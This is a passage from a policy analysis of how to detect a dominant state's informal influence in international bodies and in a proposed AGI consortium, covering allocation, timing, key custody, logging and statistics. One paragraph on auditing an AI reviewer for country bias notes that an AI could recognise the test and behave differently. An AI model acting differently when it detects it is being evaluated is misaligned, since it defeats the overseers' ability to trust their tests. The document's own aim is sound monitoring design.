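Kersting and Kilby propose checking whether China's own projects get less preparation, fewer audits and faster payment than other borrowers' projects, and whether the Bank treats China's friends better. Competition could also explain better treatment, because the Bank may ease its terms for countries that could borrow from China instead. Kersting and Kilby cite research that found fewer conditions on Bank loans to African countries that received more Chinese assistance. If competition is the cause, better treatment should go to countries that get more money from China, whereas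 leverage should favor countries closer to China, and its effect should weaken if China borrows less from the Bank. In debt forecasts, countries aligned with China received worse ratings than their economies justified, which suggests that China does not have broad leverage.

### What documents can show

Even a pattern that passes these tests leaves open who acted. Forster, Kentikelenis and Seabrooke, in *Board games*, looked for the answer in transcripts of 3,111 IMF board discussions about low- and middle-income countries between 1995 and 2015. They sorted the behavior of the G5 into four strategies:

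| Strategy | How the researchers identified it |
|---|---|
| Leadership | Among the first five speakers, and among the fifth of participants who spoke longest |
| Network | Supported views that allies had already expressed |
| Open | Spoke after the first five, for at least an equal share of the time |
| Weak | Spoke after the first five, for less than an equal share |

The order of speakers matters because early speakers set the topic. A former director told the researchers that he asked for a particular slot and sometimes arranged for an ally to go first. The United States led 16 percent of the discussions, while none of the other four led more than 6 percent. But the American share fell from more than 40 percent in 1995 to under 10 percent in 2015. France and the United Kingdom relied more on supporting others, and issued more than 120 joint statements between 2005 and 2015.

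Programs had more conditions when the United States led or worked through allies, but there is also evidence that its friends get fewer. These findings could both be true if American directors push publicly for reform in most countries and seek exceptions for friends in private. They may also speak most about programs that were already strict or controversial, in which case their speeches did not cause the extra conditions.

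Transcripts cover only what happens in board meetings. In Stone's account, American officials do their most important work before the staff's proposal reaches the board. The fall in leadership could therefore mean that the United States lost influence, or that it relied more on private contacts.

Accounts of negotiations can help identify who made a decision and who objected. Park and Stone describe how IMF staff responsible for Latin America wanted to suspend Argentina's program in 2001, but their superiors overruled them. The board raised doubts in May, but the deputy finance ministers of the G7 had already decided to waive the missed conditions. After Argentina missed more targets in August, the US Treasury took over the negotiations from the IMF and persuaded the other G7 governments to accept the result. A regression would show only that Argentina received lenient treatment. Researchers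 can also use minutes to test a statistical interpretation. Copelovitch, for example, reports signs of traded favors in the board's records on Mexico and South Korea.

Government archives add the views of the officials who pressed these organizations. The political scientist Timothy McKeown used US records from 1957 to 1982 to study how American officials assessed their control of multilateral organizations. Internal assessments are useful because their writers were not trying to persuade the public. However, an official may exaggerate a success to impress a superior, or take credit for a decision the organization's staff would have made anyway.

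Archives usually open too late to help anyone stop an intervention, but researchers can use them to test whether an indicator works. They could list the loans for which the files record American pressure and compare that list with the loans that a statistical model identified as exceptions. If the model found most of the recorded cases and raised few false alarms, researchers could reasonably trust it for recent years, whose files are still closed.

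### A checklist for judging a claim

Few studies can pass every check below, but a finding that fails several of them is not good evidence that one member has informal influence.

1. Identify the benchmark, and make sure it includes the main facts that should decide the case, such as foreign reserves for an IMF loan.
2. Find out which cases are missing, especially countries that never applied.
3. Try another reasonable alignment score, since Copelovitch and Powers found that the choice of score can reverse the result.
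4. Add scores for the other large members, and look at decisions on which they disagreed with the dominant member.
5. Include officials' beliefs and companies' interests, and consider whether they are rival causes or ways for the member to exert influence.
6. Look for the effect where the theory predicts none. If it appears there too, something else is probably causing it.
7. Check whether the effect changes when the member's own politics change or when another member takes the lead.
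8. Count the cases that produce the result, because an impressive average may depend on nine projects.
9. Look for records of who acted and when. If there are none, the staff may have acted on their own, as Clark and Dolan concluded about conditions at the World Bank.

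## Which indicators could be adapted to an AGI consortium

The studies of the IMF, the World Bank and the UN draw on decades of loans, payments and appointments. An AGI consortium would begin with no record, and it would distribute computing power and access to AI models instead of loans. To monitor it for informal influence, members would have to rebuild each indicator around the consortium's rules and records.

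### What exists so far

In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the research organization Forethought defines an international AGI project as one that several governments sponsor and meaningfully oversee. Judging by public announcements, no such project existed in early December 2026.

The nearest thing to an AGI consortium is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes a pool of public computing capacity and private investment. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, the governments are preparing a public consortium that will own a non-profit laboratory. They are considering contributing 100 million hours a year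 on GPUs, the specialized chips that run AI, which is enough to run about 11,400 chips continuously.

EFAI resembles an AGI consortium in its ownership, but AGI is not among its announced goals. Its planned research covers models of the physical world, learning methods, simulation and tools for scientists. The laboratory will choose the projects and divide the computing among them, but the founders have not yet settled how to split the computing hours between states. EFAI could still be a useful trial for some of the indicators if its members write down how they plan to divide the computing before they start.

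Other recent agreements stop short of joint ownership. In the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026, the United States and nine partners promised to protect AI supply chains (VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026)). The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* lists five working groups on matters such as adoption and security, none of which is tasked with building a model. The Kyoto Vision, which the United States and 16 other countries endorsed in October, aims to widen scientists' access to advanced computing (IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026)). Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reports that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission want mandatory testing and possibly an international oversight body. CERN, the European physics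 laboratory that many writers suggest as a template for a joint AI project, plans to build a model with the French company Mistral, but only for particle collisions (CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*).

### A design with 52 percent for one member

Forethought's proposal is concrete enough to work with, although its author calls it work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The project would have nine founding members. Five of them, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence as the Five Eyes. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, matter to the production of advanced chips. The members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project, which would hire one or more AI companies to do the development.

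Votes would follow equity, except that companies would get none. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would be for countries "in good standing", meaning those that keep the project's rules, whether or not they join. The remaining 23 percent would go on sale in stages to other countries and to companies.

A simple majority would settle most matters. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, which is six of the nine. Forethought's summary names three kinds:

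- alignment targets, meaning the values and limits that developers train into the AI (these have nothing to do with a country's alignment score)
- the release of model weights, the numbers a model has learned in training, which anyone with enough computing power can use to run it
- deployment, or putting a model into use

With 52 percent of the voting power, the United States would win every simple-majority vote by itself. If the board voted 52 to 48 to reserve half of the research computing for American universities, the United States would be exercising the formal control that the treaty gave it, even if other members objected. At the IMF, the United States can't approve a loan alone, so a pattern of favors points to influence beyond its votes.

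Researchers therefore have to look for informal influence in the major decisions, where the United States needs other members, and in the many matters managers and contractors settle without asking the board. Informal influence could also affect which of the two voting rules applies. For example, Forethought does not define deployment, so managers could let the developer use a new model internally to speed up AI research and call this testing, and six founders would never have to agree. A simple safeguard is to publish every decision that managers classified as ordinary but at least one founder considered major.

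The draft treaty in Forethought's appendix expands the list of major decisions to include the choice of AI company, the exclusion of would-be members, judgments about which countries are in good standing, and enforcement. But it leaves out the requirement that six founders agree. Neither version lists starting, enlarging or pausing a training run as a major decision, although the draft requires two thirds of the votes for the safety policy that would govern development.

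The two-thirds rule is also weaker than it looks because some of the equity may carry no votes. The table shows the arithmetic, which is not in the proposal.

| Equity that carries votes | US share of the votes |
|---|---|
| All of it | 52 of 100 (52.0%) |
| All except the 23 percent for sale | 52 of 77 (67.5%) |
| Only the founders' equity | 52 of 67 (77.6%) |

The second row would apply on the first day, before anyone had bought the equity for sale, and again later if companies bought all of it. The third would apply on the first day if countries in good standing received profits but no votes, which Forethought leaves unclear. In both rows the United States alone has more than two thirds of the votes. The only remaining check would be the requirement that six founders agree, and the draft treaty doesn't include it. The drafters could avoid this by requiring two thirds of all equity, including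 equity without votes.

When all the equity carries votes, the United States and the other eight founders together have 67 percent, barely more than two thirds. If no other country supported a proposal, any founder with an average share could block it alone. Its vote would be worth buying, as an elected member's vote on the Security Council is.

### Intelsat and the company that ran it

Forethought modeled its proposal on Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global satellite communications network. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964 (Hadshar 2025, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*). The United States started with 60.1 percent of the votes, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5 percent. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 percent on top of the American votes. Because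 this rule required a fixed amount of support from other members, a rise in the American share could not have made it meaningless, as it could Forethought's two-thirds requirement.

Votes measure only part of the American influence in Intelsat, since most of its decisions were unanimous. Comsat, a private American company that the US government had set up under a 1962 law, managed Intelsat for its first 15 years. The US president appointed three of Comsat's fifteen directors. Comsat awarded the development contracts and had ordered the first satellite before the other countries signed the agreement. When the members renegotiated, they capped the American vote at 40 percent and took the management away from Comsat, with a transition that lasted until 1979.

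If an AGI consortium hired an American AI company, the company would plan the experiments, draft most technical papers and know about problems before any government did. The US government would benefit even without controlling the company, because the company would depend on American permits, contracts and courts.

Neither Forethought nor Hadshar proposes indicators of informal influence. The adaptations below are inferences from the research on existing organizations, the ranking at the end is a judgment, and the figures in the examples are invented.

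### Loans become computing, access, contracts and benefits

The closest equivalent to a loan is a computing quota, the amount of processor time that a member's researchers may use. The benchmark would be the formula the board adopted, so analysts would not have to estimate one as they do for the IMF. The data would also be better, because the software that assigns jobs to chips can record who ran each job, on how many chips and for how long.

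Total hours are not enough, however. Suppose two members each receive 200,000 hours in a quarter. One gets 2,000 chips at once for about four days, and the other gets 100 chips for twelve weeks. Only the first can run an experiment that needs 2,000 chips working together. Similarly, according to Libnanews, the value of EFAI's hours will depend on the machines and on whether researchers can group enough of them. The record should therefore include the type of chip, the size of each block and any interruptions.

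Quotas would also miss a great deal, because most of the computing would probably go to the consortium's own training runs. Those runs belong to all the members, but one member may have more say than the others over their purpose. A monitor could track how much of the shared computing serves one government's requests, such as work on military planning. If that government also paid for extra computing on the condition that it be used for such work, this would be a form of earmarked funding.

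Access to finished models could also serve as an indicator. Under Forethought's proposal, countries in good standing would get cheap but restricted access through an API, which lets them use a model over a network without holding its weights. A country would keep this status as long as it did not train a very large model (over 10²⁷ calculations) without permission or carry out cyberattacks or other aggressive acts against members. Judging whether an act was aggressive leaves much more room for opinion than checking the training limit. A researcher could compare countries with similar records and test whether those closer to the United States kept their status more often.

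The consortium could also record every request for access, including those it refuses. Studies of the IMF lack data on refusals. The consortium should record inquiries as well as formal requests, so that the data include countries discouraged from applying.

An AGI consortium could copy Intelsat's contract rule, which gave members' companies contracts in proportion to their country's investment, but only if their price and quality were competitive. A researcher who simply compared shares of contracts with shares of investment would probably find that American companies had won more than their 52 percent share of the value, but that could reflect their technical lead. Close contests are more revealing, because when independent reviewers score an American and a foreign bid as equal, each company should win about half the time. If American companies won 28 of 40 such contests, the result would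 be hard to explain by chance.

The choice of the main AI company matters far more than any of these smaller contracts, but it happens only once or twice, which is too few times for a statistical test to be much use. The members would have to judge it from the documents.

Profit shares look like the easiest of the four to check, because the proposal divides profit in proportion to equity, but the prices the consortium charges matter more. Suppose American companies pay $80 billion for services worth $100 billion. The consortium's profit falls by $20 billion, and the United States bears 52 percent of this loss, or $10.4 billion. American companies gain $20 billion, so the country is $9.6 billion ahead at the other shareholders' expense, although every shareholder received the correct share of the profit. To detect this, a monitor would have to compare the prices that different members' companies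 paid for the same service.

As with conditionality at the IMF, none of these tests can detect influence over the original design. Intelsat, for example, based voting shares on telephone traffic and counted domestic calls of more than two thousand kilometers, which raised the American share by including calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. A test that used this formula as its benchmark would not have detected the advantage.

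Allocation is the indicator that would adapt best, because it has a written benchmark and concerns decisions that managers and contractors make every day.

### UN votes become positions recorded in advance

UN voting scores would be nearly useless for comparing the founding members with one another. All nine are close partners, so their scores would differ much less than those of all countries, making estimates of *b* less precise. If the standard deviation of the founders' scores were a quarter of that for all countries, a study would need about sixteen times as many cases to estimate *b* equally well.

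The scores would still work for the more than 180 UN members outside the founding group. Their votes differ widely, and they would be the countries seeking access to models or trying to stay in good standing.

General foreign policy is also a poor guide to what governments think about AI. Of the nine proposed founders, the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan and South Korea signed the San Francisco Declaration on supply chains. Canada and the Netherlands did not, but they signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, which commits companies to some independent testing and which the United States has not signed (BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). Germany and New Zealand signed neither, although IANS reports that both endorsed the Kyoto Vision with the United States.

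A score based on such signatures would be better than one based on UN votes, but still crude, because a government may stay out of a declaration when nobody invited it, or sign one as a favor. The consortium could do better by asking each founder to record its position on every major decision before bargaining starts, in a sealed document that nobody opens until after the vote.

For example, suppose the board must decide how many months of safety testing a model needs before deployment. The United States wants 2 months. The other founders want 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 8 and 8, and each of the nine would accept any period at least as long as the one it asked for. Suppose too that the United States already has enough votes, so only the agreement of six founders matters. Five founders would accept 5 months, and seven would accept 6. Six months is therefore the shortest period that the rules allow if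 nobody changes position, and it serves as the benchmark. A simple measure of influence is then:

shift = (benchmark − outcome) ÷ (benchmark − dominant member's position)

If the board settles on 6 months, the shift is 0. If it settles on 3, the shift is (6 − 3) ÷ (6 − 2), or 0.75, which means the outcome is three quarters of the way from what the rules alone would give the United States to what it wanted. In that case, at least five other founders must have accepted a shorter period than they asked for.

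Founders who changed their positions may have had good reasons. American experts might have presented test results that showed the model was safe, and board meetings are meant to allow persuasion by evidence. To distinguish this from pressure or trades, founders could record their positions before the technical briefing and again after it, before anyone negotiates. Changes between the two records would reflect the evidence, or at least the briefing, which the dominant member may have written. Changes after the second record are more likely to reflect pressure or trades.

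Founders who know the purpose of the record may exaggerate their preferences. The measure partly resists this because the benchmark depends on the sixth-lowest figure. If the two founders that want 8 months claimed to want 12, the benchmark would stay at 6. It would rise to 8 only if both founders that want 6 months claimed to want 8 or more. The dominant member can also distort the result. If the United States claimed to want 1 month instead of 2, the same outcome would give a shift of 0.6, which would understate its influence.

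Recording governments' positions before major decisions would give the most direct evidence of influence over those decisions, which the other indicators barely cover. But there might be only a few such decisions each year, and the method depends on governments reporting their positions honestly, so it can't serve as a warning system on its own.

### Nationality becomes control over people and keys

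A staff table would be even less informative for an AGI consortium than for the UN, because contractors would do much of the work. Suppose 156 of the 300 staff in the consortium's own office are American, or 52 percent, which matches the American share of equity. If the AI company it hires has 3,000 people on the project, 2,400 of them American, then Americans make up 77 percent of the combined workforce.

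Citizenship is also only one of the ties that matter. A Canadian engineer may work for an American company at an American site, under a security clearance from the US government. That government can end the engineer's job by withdrawing the clearance, without consulting the consortium. A useful table would therefore record each person's citizenship, employer, place of work, source of salary and the government that sponsors their clearance. It should also cover seconded staff, since governments are already interested in such arrangements. The United Kingdom and Canada, for instance, are exploring staff exchanges in their work on AI security, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*.

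The benchmark should account for the Five Eyes countries' existing arrangements for sharing secrets. Citizens of Germany, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which are outside that group, would probably wait longer for clearance at first for this reason alone. A gap in waiting times that had not narrowed after several years, or that was widest in the teams that test models and guard the weights, would be harder to excuse.

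For a few posts, a monitor can assess influence without regressions or past cases. Forethought proposes that the project encrypt the model weights and, if technically possible, divide the key among the nine founding members so that unlocking the weights requires six of them to agree. A monitor could count how many parts one government could obtain without another government's consent. Suppose the United States holds its own part, two allies store theirs in facilities that American companies run, and an official whose clearance depends on Washington keeps a fourth. The United States formally holds one part but may be able to obtain four, two short of the number needed.

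Forethought wants the leaders of all founding members to have kill switches for every data center. A monitor would need to run a drill to find out how many founders could operate theirs without the American network or help from American technicians.

Counting who holds the keys to the model's weights measures control only while the weights are in storage. While a model is running, the data center has the weights in a usable form, and half of the project's computing would be in the United States. Who operates those data centers may matter more than who holds the keys.

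Staff nationality will be a less useful indicator of influence as AI systems take over more of the work. A program that reviews access requests or drafts safety reports has no citizenship, but it may still favor one member because of its training or instructions. Forethought's draft treaty would partly address this by allowing rules that prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person.

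A monitor could test an AI reviewer for favoritism by giving it 1,000 access requests, then the same 1,000 with only the applicant's country changed. Human staff can't be tested this way, because nobody can ask an IMF mission chief to negotiate the same program twice, once with a friend of the United States and once with a rival. Any consistent difference in the AI reviewer's recommendations would come from the country name. Some difference might be justified, for example if one country has a record of stealing technology, so the monitor would also need to give the reviewer each country's record and test whether equal records led to equal treatment. The test would not help if the AI recognized it as a test and behaved differently.

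Counting each country's staff is worthwhile because it is easy and can begin on the first day, but it shows only who has the opportunity to influence decisions. Counting the keys and switches each government controls is far more valuable because it shows what that government could do by itself.

### Payments become tests, approvals and holds

Studies of timing at the World Bank and the IMF measured how quickly money arrived. The equivalent in an AGI consortium would be how quickly safety tests are completed, access is approved, and security holds are lifted. A security hold is a temporary stop on a person, a model or a site while someone investigates a concern. Holds are especially open to abuse because they need little evidence, the reason may be secret, and they can delay a rival's project for weeks without any formal refusal.

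For each event, the consortium would need to record when it started and ended, who requested it, who ended it and what reason they gave. The benchmark should be the usual duration for the same kind of test, request or hold on models of the same generation, because new models may take longer to test and new tools may make testing faster.

The monitor would then compare these durations with the dominant state's calendar, including elections, summits, budget votes and major product launches by its companies. Suppose holds normally last 5 days for American institutions and 12 days for others. The 7-day gap might exist because Americans already have the right clearances. But if American holds last 3 days and the others 20 in the month before a US election, the gap grows to 17 days, and clearances can't easily explain the extra 10.

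As with Argentina's IMF program, a single date is hard to interpret. On 16 November 2026, three days before President Trump was due to meet President Xi, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centers abroad. The restriction could have been a move in those negotiations. But The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* mentions a scandal involving the chipmaker Nvidia, which had already exposed disagreements within the US government over chip restrictions. Either event could account for the date, and officials may have been preparing the rule for months. The same problem would arise in an AGI consortium whenever an approval or a hold coincided with a summit.

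Changes in pace are harder to interpret for safety tests than for loans. A borrower always wants its money sooner, so a faster payment is a favor. A faster safety test may be a favor to a member that wants to use the model, but it also exposes every other member to more risk. The dominant member may want its own projects tested quickly and other members' projects delayed. For each type of event, the monitor has to decide in advance whether speeding up or slowing down would count as a favor, and to which member. Otherwise any change in pace can look suspicious.

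A consortium whose voting threshold falls after a deadline should also check whether disputed decisions cluster just after that deadline, and whether the staff's papers were late in those cases. At Intelsat, the support needed on top of the American votes fell from 12.5 to 8.5 percent if members had not agreed after 60 days on certain matters, including budgets, contracts and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 percent, so the United States could then go ahead without any European support. Waiting was within the rules, but persuading the staff to hold back a paper until the deadline had passed would have been informal influence.

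Timing is a strong indicator for an AGI consortium because the dates are recorded automatically and most of the decisions never reach the board. It could also show a change within weeks. Forethought argues that during very fast AI progress, even the ability to pause for a few months could be hugely valuable. A study that needs ten years of data, as most studies of the IMF did, would come far too late to protect the other members.

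### Ranking the four

The ranking depends mostly on whether an indicator has a benchmark that the dominant member can't easily manipulate and whether it covers decisions made outside the boardroom.

| Rank | Indicator | Benchmark | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allocation of computing, access, contracts and benefits | The written formula, or equal bids | The formula may already favor one member |
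| 2 | Timing of tests, approvals and holds | Usual duration for the same kind of case | Secret but genuine security reasons |
| 3 | Control over staff, clearances and keys | Equity shares for staff, six of nine for keys | Shows opportunity, not use |
| 4 | Alignment, through positions recorded in advance | What the voting rules would allow | Few decisions, and members may misstate their views |

Allocation ranks ahead of timing because a monitor can compare allocations with a rule the members agreed on. Judging timing requires an estimate of normal durations, and in a new consortium's first year or two, a monitor might have only a handful of completed safety tests to base it on. If the board never adopted an allocation formula, timing would rank first.

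Staffing ranks below both because an official's position does not show what the official did with it. The exception is the count of key parts, which would rank first if it were ranked separately, because a government that could unlock the weights without the others' agreement would have escaped their control, whatever the remaining indicators showed.

Recorded positions rank last of the four indicators as a warning system, but only they bear directly on alignment targets, the release of weights and deployment. They would also make the other three more useful by showing which governments disagreed with the United States about AI, so that computing quotas, approvals and holds could be compared between those governments and the rest. The consortium will log computing jobs and access requests anyway, but it will have a record of a government's position before bargaining only if someone asks for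 it at the time. The founders would therefore have to start recording positions with their first major decision, which is probably the choice of the company that will build the AI.

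## Designing the monitoring of an AGI consortium

The founders would need to agree on how to monitor the consortium before they allocate any computing power, because a member already receiving favors has a reason to vote against monitoring. The IMF and the World Bank have evaluation offices, auditors and a complaints procedure, and their experience shows where such arrangements fail.

### Fixing the rules before the first decision

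Until 2021 the World Bank published *Doing Business*, an annual ranking of countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. The law firm WilmerHale investigated changes staff had made to the data for four countries in two editions. Its report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), found that some of the changes broke no written rule. In 2019 a director brought in a new scoring method weeks before publication, after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. Staff said the Bank never announced and applied a new method in the same cycle, but none could produce a rule against it. The director maintained that the new method was more accurate.

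A written rule is not enough if managers can change it in the middle of a case. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The IMF and the Crises in Greece, Ireland, and Portugal* (2016) describes such a change in May 2010. The IMF could lend far above its normal limits only if the borrower's debt was very likely to be sustainable, and Greece's was not. Two sentences in the staff's paper on the Greek loan created an exception for crises that might spread to other countries. The directors had no advance notice, and few of them understood the change until one director raised it at the meeting. According to the evaluation office, the euro area governments had not asked for the change. The IMF removed the exception in January 2016.

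A researcher who used the IMF's rules as the benchmark would have found that the Greek loan complied with them, because the board changed the rules and approved the loan in the same decision. An AGI consortium could prevent this by submitting each rule change to the board in a separate paper, with a month's notice, and not applying it to any case already open. The monitor could also keep calculating results under the old rule for a year, so that members could see who gained from the new one.

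The benchmark rules should specify the formula for dividing computing power, the criteria for access and their weights, and the normal duration of each kind of test and hold. They should also define which outcomes count as favors.

### What to log

The log should open an entry at the first inquiry, before anyone makes a formal request, and record:

- who asked, for what, and on which date
- the technical score, which reviewers give before they learn who the applicant is
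- every later change to the score, with the name of the person who made it and the reason
- each contact with a government about the request
- the decision, its date, the official responsible and the written reason

Changes to the score matter most, as *Doing Business 2018* shows. On 16 October 2017 a manager approved the final version, in which China had fallen from 78th place to 85th, and authorized its release to the printer. Over the next few days, senior officials held several meetings about China's rank. The team then reopened the data and changed three figures, which moved China back to 78th. When the World Bank published the report on 31 October, China's rank appeared unchanged, so the published rankings alone would not have revealed the favor.

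The team had looked for figures that a reasonable person could question, so each change was defensible on its own. A log would have recorded three changes after final approval, all in favor of one country. Machen and colleagues attribute the pressure to aides of the Bank's president, to its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, and to one of her advisers. The Bank was then negotiating a capital increase, and China's support mattered. The inquiry did not accuse Chinese officials of misconduct. Georgieva, who later became head of the IMF, said she disagreed "fundamentally" with its findings about her role (niepelt.ch's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*).

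The log should be detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the analysis. Clark and Dolan could study World Bank conditions only because they obtained a record of each one. The UN's staff tables can mislead because they leave out most consultants.

Founders would also record their positions before each major decision. To keep these records secret and unaltered until the vote, each founder could send the others a digital fingerprint of its record, a short code that changes completely if a single word changes. After the vote, the founder would release the record so the others could check that it matched. Each record should include some random text, because otherwise someone could identify its contents by fingerprinting every likely answer.

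### How many decisions a test needs

Suppose the monitor wants to know whether American requests succeed more often than equally good requests from other members. The usual standard is a test at the 5 percent level with 80 percent power. Such a test reports a gap one time in twenty when there is none, and it detects a real gap of the chosen size four times in five. If the two approval rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of decisions needed in each group is:

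*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

To tell 60 percent from 50 percent, the calculation is 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.25) ÷ 0.01, or 385, where 7.85 comes from the two error rates. The table assumes that half of the decisions concern American requests.

| Approval rates | Decisions per group | Total | Years needed at 40 decisions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 50% | 385 | 770 | 19 |
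| 70% and 50% | 91 | 182 | 4.6 |
| 80% and 50% | 36 | 72 | 1.8 |

If a board makes 40 major decisions a year, significance tests can't reliably detect favoritism in them. With 20 decisions in each group, a test on one year's data would detect a gap between 60 and 50 percent only about one time in ten. The test would become reliable only when the gap was close to 88 against 50 percent, which would be obvious without a test. A finding of "no significant difference" would therefore provide almost no evidence of whether the dominant member was influencing the board's major decisions.

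### Too many alarms

A monitor that runs many tests will probably raise false alarms. Ten indicators tested every quarter make 40 tests a year. At the 5 percent level, about two of them will raise an alarm even if nothing is wrong. On average, one will suggest that the dominant member is doing well and the other that it is doing badly. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 87 percent. Members would soon learn to ignore the alarms, and the dominant member could cite past false alarms to dismiss a real one.

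Tightening the significance threshold to 0.5 percent would reduce false alarms to about one every five years, but detecting a gap between 60 and 50 percent would take 653 decisions per group instead of 385.

The monitor could instead keep the 5 percent level and wait for the same indicator to cross it in the same direction two quarters running. This would produce 40 × 0.05 × 0.025 = 0.05 false alarms a year on average, or one in twenty years. It would also delay detection by three months and reduce power, since a gap that one test would detect 80 percent of the time would be detected by both tests only 64 percent of the time. A sensible compromise is to let one crossing trigger a small step, such as reading some files, and to reserve formal action for the second.

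### Pooling the small decisions

The consortium would make far more small decisions than large ones. Suppose it receives 3,200 access requests a year, half of them American. That would be 400 American requests and 400 others each quarter, which seems enough to detect a gap between 60 and 50 percent.

But the requests are not independent. If 40 institutions on each side send ten requests each, a good laboratory will tend to succeed every time and a poor one will tend to fail. Statisticians allow for this by reducing the sample:

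effective number = requests ÷ [1 + (requests per institution − 1) × *r*]

Here *r* measures how alike the outcomes of one institution's requests are, from 0 to 1. If *r* is 0.2, the 400 requests give as much information as 143 independent ones (400 ÷ 2.8). Waiting doesn't help much if the same institutions keep applying. After a year, the 1,600 requests per group are equivalent to 182 independent ones, and this effective number can never rise above 200 (40 ÷ 0.2).

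The technical score can solve this problem, because requests from the same laboratory are similar largely in their quality. If comparing requests with similar scores reduces *r* to 0.05, two quarters of data are equivalent to 410 independent requests per group, which is enough. Without good scores, the log would be easier to dispute, and detecting anything from it would take much longer.

The monitor can also pool decisions of different kinds, such as access requests, computing blocks and security holds. It should first compare the groups within each kind and then combine the gaps, because raw totals can mislead, as they did for the 200 loan applications.

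### Reviewing the large decisions one by one

The monitor has to judge each of the few major decisions on its documents. The technical staff would file a recommendation before managers discussed the matter with any government, and managers would file their own proposal with reasons. After the vote, reviewers would compare the two documents with the founders' recorded positions and the list of contacts. If the proposal had moved from the recommendation toward the American position, they would look for new evidence that explained the change. An unexplained change would be a fair reason to question the officials concerned, though not proof of pressure.

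A review of past decisions depends on complete records. The evaluators of the IMF's euro area loans found that staff had prepared many documents outside the normal channels and kept some of them in personal files. Small groups had studied the options for a loan to a euro area country so secretly that few people at the IMF knew the groups existed. In some cases the evaluators could not determine who had made a decision. WilmerHale had a similar problem at the World Bank, which erases employees' phones when they leave or change devices. An AGI consortium should therefore treat an incomplete file on a major decision as a warning sign, and keep officials' messages for at least ten years.

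Some reviews have to finish before the decision takes effect. In 2016 the IMF set up a procedure for complaints that its economic assessments treated countries unequally. Under *Evenhandedness of Fund Surveillance* (2016), a justified complaint can lead to changes in future practice, but the IMF will not alter the assessment that caused it. That is tolerable for a report on a country's economy, but nobody can take back a model's weights once they are released. The consortium could require a ten-day review before any release or deployment, with a shorter one when six founders agree there is an emergency.

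### Who sees the data and what an alarm triggers

Every founder should be able to analyze the full log, apart from secret entries, so that none has to rely on the monitor's own analysis. Smaller countries need some of this data too, because under Forethought's plan only countries with more than 1 percent of the investment would sit on the board, while many others would request access to models. Each of these others should at least see its own scores and decisions next to anonymous figures for similar requests.

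The IMF's complaints procedure shows what happens when complainants lack such data. A director must submit a concrete, well-substantiated written case. A committee of IMF staff then compares the country with others in similar circumstances, and members step aside if the case concerns their own department or home country. According to the IMF (2016), some directors thought the process so burdensome that it would discourage complaints. Many also wanted outside experts to have a larger or permanent role, to make the committee more independent and build confidence in the process. The board agreed not to publish management's annual reports on the complaints, at least at first.

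The log would supply most of the evidence in the consortium, and the alarm rules would set the consequences in advance. The table gives one possible version.

| Signal | Response | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| An indicator crosses the 5 percent line once | The monitor reads 30 randomly chosen files | 2 weeks |
| It crosses again in the same direction, or someone changes a locked score without a reason | Managers answer in writing to all founders, and an official from another member must countersign such decisions | 30 days |
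| A major decision has an incomplete file | The decision waits until six of the nine founders accept it | Before it takes effect |
| One government could unlock the weights alone | The founders move the key parts | At once |

The first two responses are meant for an alarm that may be false. Reading files takes little effort, and requiring a second signature delays decisions without reversing them. Before managers or the monitor blame the dominant member, they should go through the earlier checks for other explanations.

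### Keeping the monitor independent

The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office has strong formal protection. Its *2025 Annual Report* (2025) states that it is independent of management and staff, works at arm's length from the board, has its own budget and can see any internal document, with very limited exceptions. In practice, its euro area team received some sensitive papers only after the Managing Director intervened, when a draft of its report was already circulating among the staff. The office's budget has not grown in real terms since 2010.

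The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office is a hard model to copy because its mandate requires it to avoid interfering with current programs. Several directors and senior officials argued that this ruled out any study of Greece's first loan, because a second was still running. A majority disagreed and the office went ahead, but it left out the second loan. A monitor under the same restriction could be barred from examining an AGI consortium's decisions until it was too late to change them.

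Reporting a problem repeatedly doesn't guarantee that it gets fixed. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Recurring Issues from a Decade of Evaluation* (2014) lists equal treatment of members among the five issues that the office's reports had raised most often, and concludes that challenges remained in all five despite the IMF's efforts.

In a consortium where one member holds 52 percent of the votes, simple-majority voting would let that member appoint the monitor, cut its budget and dismiss it. The treaty should require six founders to agree on each of these steps, fix the budget in advance as a share of the project's spending, and give the monitor's head a single term. The log should come directly from the machines rather than through the company that builds the AI, and several members should hold copies. Security clearances are a harder problem, because a monitor who needs American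 permission to enter an American data center can lose that permission overnight. A multinational inspection team would help only if the treaty obliged the host to admit it.

Proposals for wider oversight raise the same difficulty. OpenAI has backed a US-led global AI governance body that would include China (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog*, 2026). Such a body might do useful work on safety standards, but it would be a poor choice to investigate American influence.

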